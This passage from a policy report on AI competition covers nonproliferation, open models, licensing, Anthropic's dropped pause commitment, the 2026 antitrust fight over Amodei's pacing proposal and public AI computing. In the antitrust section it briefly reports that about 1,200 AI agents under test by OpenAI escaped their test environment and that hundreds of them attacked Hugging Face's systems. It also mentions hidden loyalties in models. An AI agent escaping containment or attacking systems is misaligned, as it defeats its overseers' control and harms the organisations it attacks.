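A government can reduce the number of competitors by creating a single project or by restricting who may build or hold powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call such restrictions "nonproliferation", a term borrowed from nuclear arms control. These policies include licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models.

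Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these restrictions concentrate the market and leave many applications dependent on the same few models. An attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in all the applications that use that model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only employees of the permitted companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone stole a model or discovered a cheap way to train one.

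Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. A terrorist who gets instructions from an AI model still needs materials and equipment, so a government can screen orders for synthetic biological material whether the instructions came from AI or a textbook. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that nuclear controls could concentrate on enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Advanced chips come close, because every maker of them depends on ASML. But the scarcity of chips mainly hinders the training of new models and does much less to stop people from running a model they have already copied.

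Since open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can provide a delay of at most a few months. For a longer delay, a government would need continuing authority over which models and research people could publish. A few months may still be valuable, and they accept that testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare. Whether the delay justifies the restrictions depends on whether hospitals, power companies and others use it to repair their systems.

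Narayanan and Kapoor argue that encouraging open models and competition would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they concede the main point of the safety argument, that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend encouraging both cautiously while preparing to change course. This approach suits merger rules and subsidies, which a government can reverse, better than open model releases, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

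### Open-weight models as a check on power

The same permanence makes open-weight models useful against concentrated power. A developer that has published a model can't later raise its price or cut off a customer who competes with it. A newspaper or opposition party with the computers to run an open model could keep using it even if the government and every AI company wanted them to stop.

This protection is weakest against a group with a secret model far better than any published one. The companies that release open models may also decide to stop.

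Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that open models present a dilemma. Weak open models raise few safety concerns but do little to reduce the power of the leading companies. A model strong enough to challenge those companies would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and nobody can enforce safeguards on it after release. The American government was already restricting Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which had safeguards, so they think it would be unlikely to accept an equally capable model without safeguards. They also doubt that private investors will pay for many frontier models that anyone can copy.

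One proposal is to create research institutions, permanently funded by government, industry and philanthropists, where independent researchers could study frontier models from the inside. These institutions could advise lawmakers who now depend on the companies for expertise, and help uncover hidden loyalties in a model. They would spread knowledge of the best models more than access to them, so they would do less for a small company that needed a model to build on.

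### Licences and small companies

In the racing model, a minimum safety level would also reduce danger without reducing the number of competitors. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster in the two-team example would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and it would still be 10 per cent with five teams. Real regulators can't measure safety on such a scale, but they can require tests and safeguards and refuse a licence to developers that lack them.

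Licensing can deter new developers because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a licence requires $20 million a year of testing, security and legal work, whatever the developer's size. A company with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance. An entrant with $50 million would spend 40 per cent, and might never launch. Waiting for approval also hurts an entrant more if it has no other product to sell in the meantime.

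A size threshold reduces the problem. If the rule applied only to companies with at least $500 million of revenue, the entrant would pay nothing, and a company that had just reached the threshold would pay 4 per cent of its revenue. Companies slightly below it might hold back their growth to avoid the sudden expense, which is a reason to phase the duties in. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue. Anthropic likewise recommends that whoever decides which developers must submit safety analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

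Revenue thresholds help competition but are poor for safety, because a small company can build a dangerous model. A threshold based on training cost could also miss such models. If training costs keep falling at the rate that Goldstein and Salib cite, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $12.5 million in two years, and a rule for models that cost more than $50 million would no longer cover it. One compromise would be to require a cheap initial test from every developer and reserve the expensive duties for those whose models showed dangerous abilities. A small developer with such a model would still face the full cost, so the rule would protect the public but reduce competition.

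### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic provides the clearest recent evidence that competition affects safety commitments. According to GovAI, the company promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

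Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the racing model. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

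Besides competition, Anthropic cited the difficulty of applying its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more capable models were available by the time such studies finished. The company also blamed slow government action and said that no developer could meet the strictest security standards without help from the state.

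These are the company's own reasons for giving itself more freedom, so they deserve some suspicion. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for commercial reasons would probably say much the same. Either way, Anthropic dropped a voluntary promise before keeping it might have become a burden. It had amended the policy three more times by the end of May.

The same history includes some evidence that rivals can improve each other's behaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and some companies introduced filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic activated its own safeguards in May 2025 and says it was able to do so without waiting for anyone else. The timing alone does not prove that the others were following Anthropic's example. Still, the pattern suggests that competing developers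 will copy precautions that let them stay in the race, and that competition is a much greater threat to a promise to stop.

Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A law could provide that confidence. So could an agreement between the developers to slow down, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

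## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver for slowing AI development

In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed a pacing agreement, under which rival developers would slow the growth or release of AI capabilities. He acknowledged that antitrust law might stand in the way. The law firm Holland & Knight identifies two reasons for his timing: safety research was not keeping up with AI-assisted development, and in July about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face's systems.

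### What Amodei asked for

Most of the antitrust difficulty came from his proposal for common standards and limits among developers in democracies, the only part of his plan that required competitors to agree with one another. Holland & Knight give the example of a model that can break into computer systems at a certain success rate. Its developer might have to pass agreed safety checks before training it further or releasing it. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they use AI to improve AI.

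According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join these discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Others understood the request more broadly. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

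Competitors can already have many kinds of safety discussions legally, but jointly limiting development could in principle be a crime. Some of the people who argued about the waiver were therefore arguing about different things.

### How rivals and officials responded

Amodei's competitors supported him within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. None of these statements set a limit on computing power or a date for slowing down.

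OpenAI did not think it needed the waiver. Altman wrote that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that they needed no waiver to talk about it.

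The Trump administration was hostile. The president called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. According to the Indian Express, he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Three days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, has a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

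The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their agreement in public, through the essay and the replies to it, whereas plaintiffs in a price-fixing case usually have to uncover a secret deal. They also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July, when executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. No court has yet decided whether any of this amounts to an agreement.

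The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for the best models and a steady flow of improvements, so a company that slows the improvements while charging the same price is overcharging them. If a court found that the agreement had cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month, a year's loss would be $120 million. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, so the companies would owe $360 million.

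Proving an agreement may be difficult. A company can endorse a proposal without promising to carry it out, and OpenAI had its own reasons to pause some training after the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs also concede that any slowdown had not yet affected the products people could buy. Records of the companies' private meetings could help the plaintiffs more than the public posts if they show promises about training or release dates.

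The plaintiffs object to Amodei's plan because they consider it a "shortcut" that lets companies avoid individual responsibility, not because it would slow AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects such lobbying even when companies do it together, so asking the government to limit AI development is legally much safer for them than agreeing on a limit among themselves.

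SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and move them to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate them, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling is procedural and gives little indication of who will win.

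### Which agreements between rivals are illegal

The Supreme Court has long interpreted section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, although its text bans every agreement that restrains trade. Judges have developed different ways of identifying unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or restrict output, without examining their effects. Good intentions are no defence to these "per se" offences. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, DC, had refused new appointments to represent poor defendants until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, although higher pay might have given those defendants better representation.

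Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

Courts can also give this more lenient treatment to a restriction they would normally condemn outright if it is a reasonably necessary part of a lawful joint project. Two developers that set up a shared safety laboratory could probably agree not to use each other's confidential research in their own products, but they could not use the laboratory as an excuse to fix subscription prices.

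*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the biggest obstacle to a safety defence. The society's ethical code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason is about how an agreement affects competition, so companies cannot defend one by arguing that competition itself is bad. The Court also declined to make an exception for dangerous products, because so many ordinary products can be dangerous, and left any exception to Congress.

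Amodei's argument that racing makes AI dangerous has much the same form as the engineers' argument. The Court's reasoning leaves no obvious room for a defence based on the size of the danger, even though an AI catastrophe might be far worse than a collapsed bridge. Safety can still count when it makes a product better for its buyers, such as by making an AI agent less likely to delete a customer's files. Protecting strangers from a weapon that someone else designs with AI is harder to present as a benefit to competition.

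Under EU law, an agreement about technology can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Over five years, they and Daimler had discussed how to use AdBlue, a liquid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. A car that uses more of it pollutes less but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and shared information about consumption, so each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

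The Commission objected to competitors limiting technical development together, and a pacing agreement among AI developers would do that too. This is true even though the developers would say they were agreeing to do more for public safety, while the carmakers had agreed to do less for public health than they could have. The Commission did accept some of the carmakers' cooperation, including a standard design for the opening through which drivers refill the tank. An American waiver would not bind the Commission, so developers that sell in Europe might need its approval as well.

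### Three agreements that developers might make

Suppose five developers agree to tell one another within 24 hours when they find a way around a model's safeguards. This looks lawful because each company still decides what to build, what to charge and when to release it, and all of them can repair their products sooner. A report of a flaw in an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans to its competitors, so the developers would need to be careful about details. A neutral body could remove that information before passing the report on. The group should also admit smaller developers, which would otherwise be left with less secure products.

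If the five developers adopted a common test of how well a model can attack a power grid, and published the scores before release, a court would probably treat the test as an ordinary industry standard and apply the rule of reason, provided each company decided for itself how to respond to its score. The agreement would become legally doubtful if they promised not to release any model that scored above 20 per cent, because customers could then lose a model that one of the companies would have sold them. The developers might argue that businesses will not trust AI without a common limit. A plaintiff could answer that published scores would let those businesses choose for themselves.

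Much would depend on who set the limit, whether it had a technical basis, and whether a new developer could afford the test. Companies have misused safety standards before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that this was not lobbying protected from antitrust liability.

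A joint cap on training is the hardest agreement to defend. If the five developers agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power for a year, a court might condemn the agreement outright as a restriction on output. They could reply that computing power is only an input, and that courts hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without studying its effects. That might persuade the court to apply the rule of reason, but the purpose of the cap would still be to delay better models, and its main justification would be the one the Court rejected in the engineers' case. Adding a joint laboratory would not help much, because the laboratory could operate without any limit on the members' other work.

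Holland & Knight suggests that developers invest in safety research together but set their development timelines independently. This is sensible legal advice, but it leaves most of the pressure to race in place. Sharing information about flaws does little to reassure a company that its competitors will also slow down. An agreed cap on development would do much more, but it is probably illegal.

### Legal protection that already exists

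The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by guaranteeing that courts will judge it under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit what they owe, if they lose a lawsuit, to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the example of the 10 million subscribers, that would reduce the bill from $360 million to $120 million. But the Act generally does not cover restrictions on members' research outside the project, such as a training cap. Its provisions on standards protect the organisation that writes a standard, but not the companies that take part.

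Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He was also considering new guidance on AI safety, and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement by the department and the FTC. According to Mondaq, the agencies used that statement to reassure companies that they could usually share technical information about threats and defences. It does not cover prices, output or business plans, so it is a good model for sharing security flaws but does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates.

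Voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act offer the most protection. The president can begin the process after finding a possible threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private lawsuits, unless they acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

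Slowing AI would be an unusual use of the Act, which mostly helps the government obtain supplies. But the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and Amodei had warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, so a slowdown could arguably qualify. Only the president can start the process, however, and Trump had called the danger a hoax.

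The table gives the likely position of the three invented agreements.

| Legal route | Sharing security flaws | Common test with a shared release limit | Joint training cap | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research statute | Possible as part of joint research | Limited help for the companies | Probably excluded | Can limit damages |
| Justice Department review letter | Likely to be favourable | Uncertain | Very unlikely to be favourable | Does not prevent them |
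| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Covers technical threat information | Does not settle it | Does not cover it | Does not prevent them |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possible | Possible | Possible but untested | Provides a defence |

Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption, so an agency could not by itself issue the waiver that Amodei described. An agency can explain how it reads the law or promise not to sue, and judges may find its reasoning persuasive. The FTC's January 2025 policy statement on workers' antitrust protections, for example, interpreted an exemption that already existed.

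### The arguments over an exemption

Ferguson objected to combining regulation with an exemption, which he compared to "moat-digging". Regulation could keep new companies out while an exemption allowed established ones to compete less. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar accusation and names Anthropic as a beneficiary. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest too, but smaller developers are also the ones a bad agreement would harm. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

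Officials from the Biden administration largely agreed with Ferguson. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Her point is a good reply to the claim that AI is outside the law, but it does not settle whether two developers may jointly delay their models.

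David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, made a more practical objection. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly at the frontier and told them to slow down if their models frightened them. He argued that they needed nobody's permission and would have good business reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous legal claims.

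This is legally correct, since a company can delay its own model whenever it likes. But either member of a duopoly may fear losing customers if it slows down alone. Sacks's description also strengthens the antitrust objection, because if two companies control nearly the whole frontier, an agreement between them would leave customers with almost no alternatives.

The best argument for an exemption is that companies may avoid lawful cooperation because they fear being sued. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit, which came six days after the essay. A company lawyer who thought a meeting was probably legal might still advise against it if being wrong could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Holland & Knight say that contact with government, and perhaps new safe harbours, is important because the existing statutory protection is partial.

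The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One admitted that fear of lawsuits might prevent useful cooperation but still opposed exceptions. Another worried that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, companies would ask them to weigh many other social goals. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make the models safe.

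Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

Guidance for safety talks seems well worth having, because it has little downside and most people in the dispute accept the talks. An exemption for joint caps is much harder to justify. Congress would have to pass it, and if Congress believed the danger was serious enough to do that, it could limit training by law instead. Such a law would need no agreement between competitors and would bind developers that refused to cooperate. Neither the law nor a pact among American companies would bind developers in China.

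### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

By the end of November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his second essay, described the coordination part of his plan as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. This was mainly a change of emphasis, because he had already written in September that regulation covering all American frontier developers would be the most effective method.

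Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for a law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before training, internal use and release, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access. Officials could block models that did not meet safety standards suited to their capabilities. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.

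The waiting period would pace development without an agreement between companies. Suppose a developer would otherwise use each new model to produce the next one in 120 days. A 90-day wait would make each generation take 210 days, so the developer would produce about 1.7 generations a year instead of three. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because people and older models could continue some of the work during the wait.

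Anthropic also began to slow down on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It is also testing a shorter wait of 14 days before using its strongest new models for research to make their successors more capable. In the same 120-day example, a 14-day wait would still allow about 2.7 model generations a year.

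This gives Sacks some support, since Anthropic acted without a waiver. But a delay of several weeks by a company with one of the best models is weak evidence that it would wait a year while a competitor overtook it. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready in January, and a longer delay would be a better test.

The companies still had no antitrust exemption. Federal legislation had largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders supported a bill on AI, though Trump could still veto it.

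## Public computing power and publicly built models

Antitrust law and safety rules leave private companies to build AI, while under a public option a government would provide some AI itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares a public option to public roads and the postal system in *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (Schneier on Security). Most existing programmes give researchers computing power, and a few public institutions have trained their own models. Some people also want a large joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre.

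### How a public option limits private power

A public computing centre gives customers an alternative to private cloud companies. Suppose a cloud company charges $4 an hour for a chip that costs it $2 to run, and a public centre offers the same chip for $2.50. Customers who get a place at the centre save $1.50 an hour. Whether other customers benefit depends on the centre's size. If 100 customers each rent one chip and the centre has room for ten, the company can keep charging the other 90 $4 and make a profit of $180 an hour. If it matched the public price, it would win back all 100 but make only $50. Matching would be more profitable only if the centre had room for more than 75 customers.

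Competition between private companies would lower that number, but a small public centre still mainly protects its own users. The government may be the most important of these users. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, argue that even a system reserved for government work would put pressure on suppliers, because officials could do a job themselves if the offers were poor. The government would need only enough capacity for its own work. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk's control of the satellite internet service Starlink during the war in Ukraine as a warning about depending on one supplier.

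A public programme can also set a benchmark for prices. India's government arranged access, at below the world price, to more than 18,000 AI chips owned by ten companies. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, suggest that the companies' other customers may now ask for the same rates. They also report a worry that favouring the lowest bids encourages companies to supply old chips.

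The remaining benefit is expertise, since a government that employs people who build AI can judge a contractor's claims and is harder to overcharge. Sitaraman and Pascal consider these staff as important as the computers, because decades of contracting out have left the American government with too few people who understand what it buys.

### Computing for researchers

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for computing time, data and credits for commercial models, all free of charge, according to UCR Research Computing's *KB008*. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators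 in its first two and a half years.

In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to help make the programme permanent, with $35 million over five years. The money pays for coordination, training and a single website. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the centre will not acquire physical infrastructure.

NAIRR therefore relies on computers that belong to universities, federal laboratories and companies. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. One of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised NSF a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. Sitaraman and Pascal do not consider such a programme truly public because the dominant companies supply much of what it offers.

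*The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimated that the pilot's first computers were equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. Meta alone planned to buy 350,000 that year. Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to close that October, made up 87.5 per cent of NAIRR's capacity, and its closure would have left the equivalent of about 625 H100s. NSF has since added other resources. Its published results mostly count projects, teams and students, so they are good evidence of demand but do not show any effect on cloud companies' prices.

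California plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53, the 2025 law that also regulates frontier developers, calls for a group to design it, preferably as part of the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. The law made this work depend on money from a later budget, so CalCompute was still a plan in late 2026. New York had already set up a computing centre, Empire AI, at the University at Buffalo, using state money and technical advice from researchers at partner universities.

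The European Union has a larger programme. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with staff who help people develop AI. The European Commission puts European and national spending on these centres and related supercomputers from 2021 to 2027 at about €10 billion. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time, so the programme serves businesses that NAIRR does not.

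The EU also wants up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and proposed a €20 billion fund to help build them with private partners. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. A year later, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) still described the EU as mobilising capital for them. The private partners will want to sell computing time at a profit, so the hours that contracts reserve for public use will matter more to a small developer than the number of chips.

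### Switzerland's Apertus

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a model called Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and excluded text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. Anyone may download Apertus, modify it and build commercial products on it. The developers also published their code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

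A common way to estimate the computing needed for training is to allow six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Apertus took about twice the 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations that CSET estimated for all AI projects in the early NAIRR pilot. This was less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years before Apertus. The training run used about 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, it would have cost $18 million, excluding staff and failed experiments.

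Apertus compared well with other fully open models, especially in languages other than English, but was far behind the best commercial models in difficult reasoning and programming. Customers can therefore use it as an alternative only for easier work. It may be more useful as a standard for conduct, because a company that says it cannot document its training data now has to explain why two universities could. It might answer that Apertus would be more capable if its developers had been less scrupulous.

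A similar American project, led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, will build open models for science. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, is contributing $77 million, slightly more than half the cost of this public alternative, and NSF is contributing $75 million.

### Proposals for a CERN for AI

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want different things. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has compared the gigafactories to CERN, but they would mainly provide computers for other people's projects. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research group, proposed a European laboratory that would do its own research on trustworthy AI, at a cost of about €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop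 the most advanced AI.

An exclusive laboratory would end the race if every important country joined and obeyed the ban. But it would concentrate power even more than the single Western project that Forethought studied. A laboratory with competitors would avoid that concentration but would not end the race.

CERN is an awkward model for a frontier developer. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, but publishing would be reckless for a laboratory that discovered how AI could help design a pathogen. CERN also has no commercial rivals trying to overtake it. Its biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, started in 2008, 14 years after CERN's council approved it, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. CERN is a much better model for shared computers and publishable safety research.

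### What public budgets can and cannot buy

NSF's entire budget for 2026 is $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Anthropic's infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, or $17.9 billion a year at that rate. The newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports that the White House requested $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, which would cover about 24 days of Anthropic's infrastructure costs. Those costs include serving paying customers, which a public laboratory might not do, but a government would still need many billions of dollars a year to compete at the frontier.

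Some public aims do need that scale. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a democratic countermodel to private dominance*, which summarises a white paper for the German foundation, calls for at least one fully open model as capable as the best proprietary ones. A government that wanted to defend its networks without relying on private models would also need a model close to the frontier, since attackers may have the latest tools. Safety researchers also need to examine the newest models, but giving them a legal right to inspect private models would cost far less than building a public one.

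Many other aims need much less. A model that translates official letters into Romansh or summarises tax guidance has to be dependable but not exceptionally capable. Students can use small models to learn how training works, and Lamerton and Roger's experiment on hidden loyalties used Qwen 2.5, which was far from the frontier. If a ministry had to abandon a compromised model, it could move its routine work to an older public one, provided it had enough computers to run it.

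### Suppliers, budgets and politicians

A government that buys its own computers depends less on cloud companies, but it still needs chips. The Swiss universities trained Apertus on Nvidia chips. Nvidia cannot easily take back a machine it has sold, though it can charge more for the next one. Sitaraman and Parek warn that public orders could strengthen a dominant chip supplier even while increasing competition in models and cloud computing. The designers of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Intel chips partly because Nvidia's software ties users to its hardware. But Isambard-AI, a larger public supercomputer in Bristol, uses Nvidia chips.

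Governments can also change their plans before a supercomputer is built. Britain cancelled about $1.7 billion of computing projects after the 2024 election, then revived plans for a large machine in Edinburgh. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, less than half of what Congress approved, and has asked for about $4.0 billion for 2027. Researchers who rely on public computers could lose access to them for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

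Slow decisions are a particular problem in AI. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, objected in *A critique of the call for public AI* that government papers often contain ideas six months out of date. He was responding to Sitaraman and Pascal, who cite the Apollo programme, the internet and the rapid development of Covid vaccines as evidence that the American government can innovate when the need is urgent. These examples show that it can, but they are famous successes, so they give little idea of how often such projects fail.

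Politicians might also interfere with a public model's output. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026), NSF began in April 2025 to cancel grants that investigators judged too focused on diversity, and the cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes. A government willing to do that could also tell a public laboratory to change its model's answers about an election.

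Kalash, whose main subject is public shareholdings in AI companies, would leave rules about content to general laws, enforced by independent regulators and courts. A public laboratory needs the same arrangement, to keep ministers from controlling the content its models produce. It could also publish its models and training data, as the Swiss universities did, so that outsiders could check them for political bias.

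### Whether a public developer would join the race

A public laboratory at the frontier would add another competitor to the race, which usually raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The public team might be more careful than the others, but politicians who had paid billions to beat a foreign rival would not want their team to come second.

Sitaraman and Pascal think the government should still be able to build frontier models, partly to do its own safety research. They argue that if an extremely dangerous system appears, public employees should be the first to deal with it. Officials could keep it in a classified facility, would have no commercial reason to release it early, and have long experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a careless release, but a secret model that only officials can use would give a president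 the exclusive access that Hadshar, Davidson and Finnveden consider a route to a coup.

The racing objection hardly applies to public models below the frontier. Companies did not have to shorten their safety tests to stay ahead of Apertus, for example. A public developer could also choose to build a different kind of AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want governments to treat AI as a commons and to favour tools that people direct over agents that act on their own.

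Public models that stay below the frontier have less influence over the companies at the frontier. A free public model can limit what those companies charge for translation or simple office work, but a customer who needs the best model available will still have to buy it from them.

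## Company structures meant to protect a public mission

Two of the private frontier AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written a public purpose into their legal structures. The aim is a mission lock, a legal structure that stops owners or managers from abandoning that purpose. One way to judge such a structure is to ask who could stop a decision that would earn the company money but harm the public, and who chose that person.

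### Nonprofit control and the profit cap

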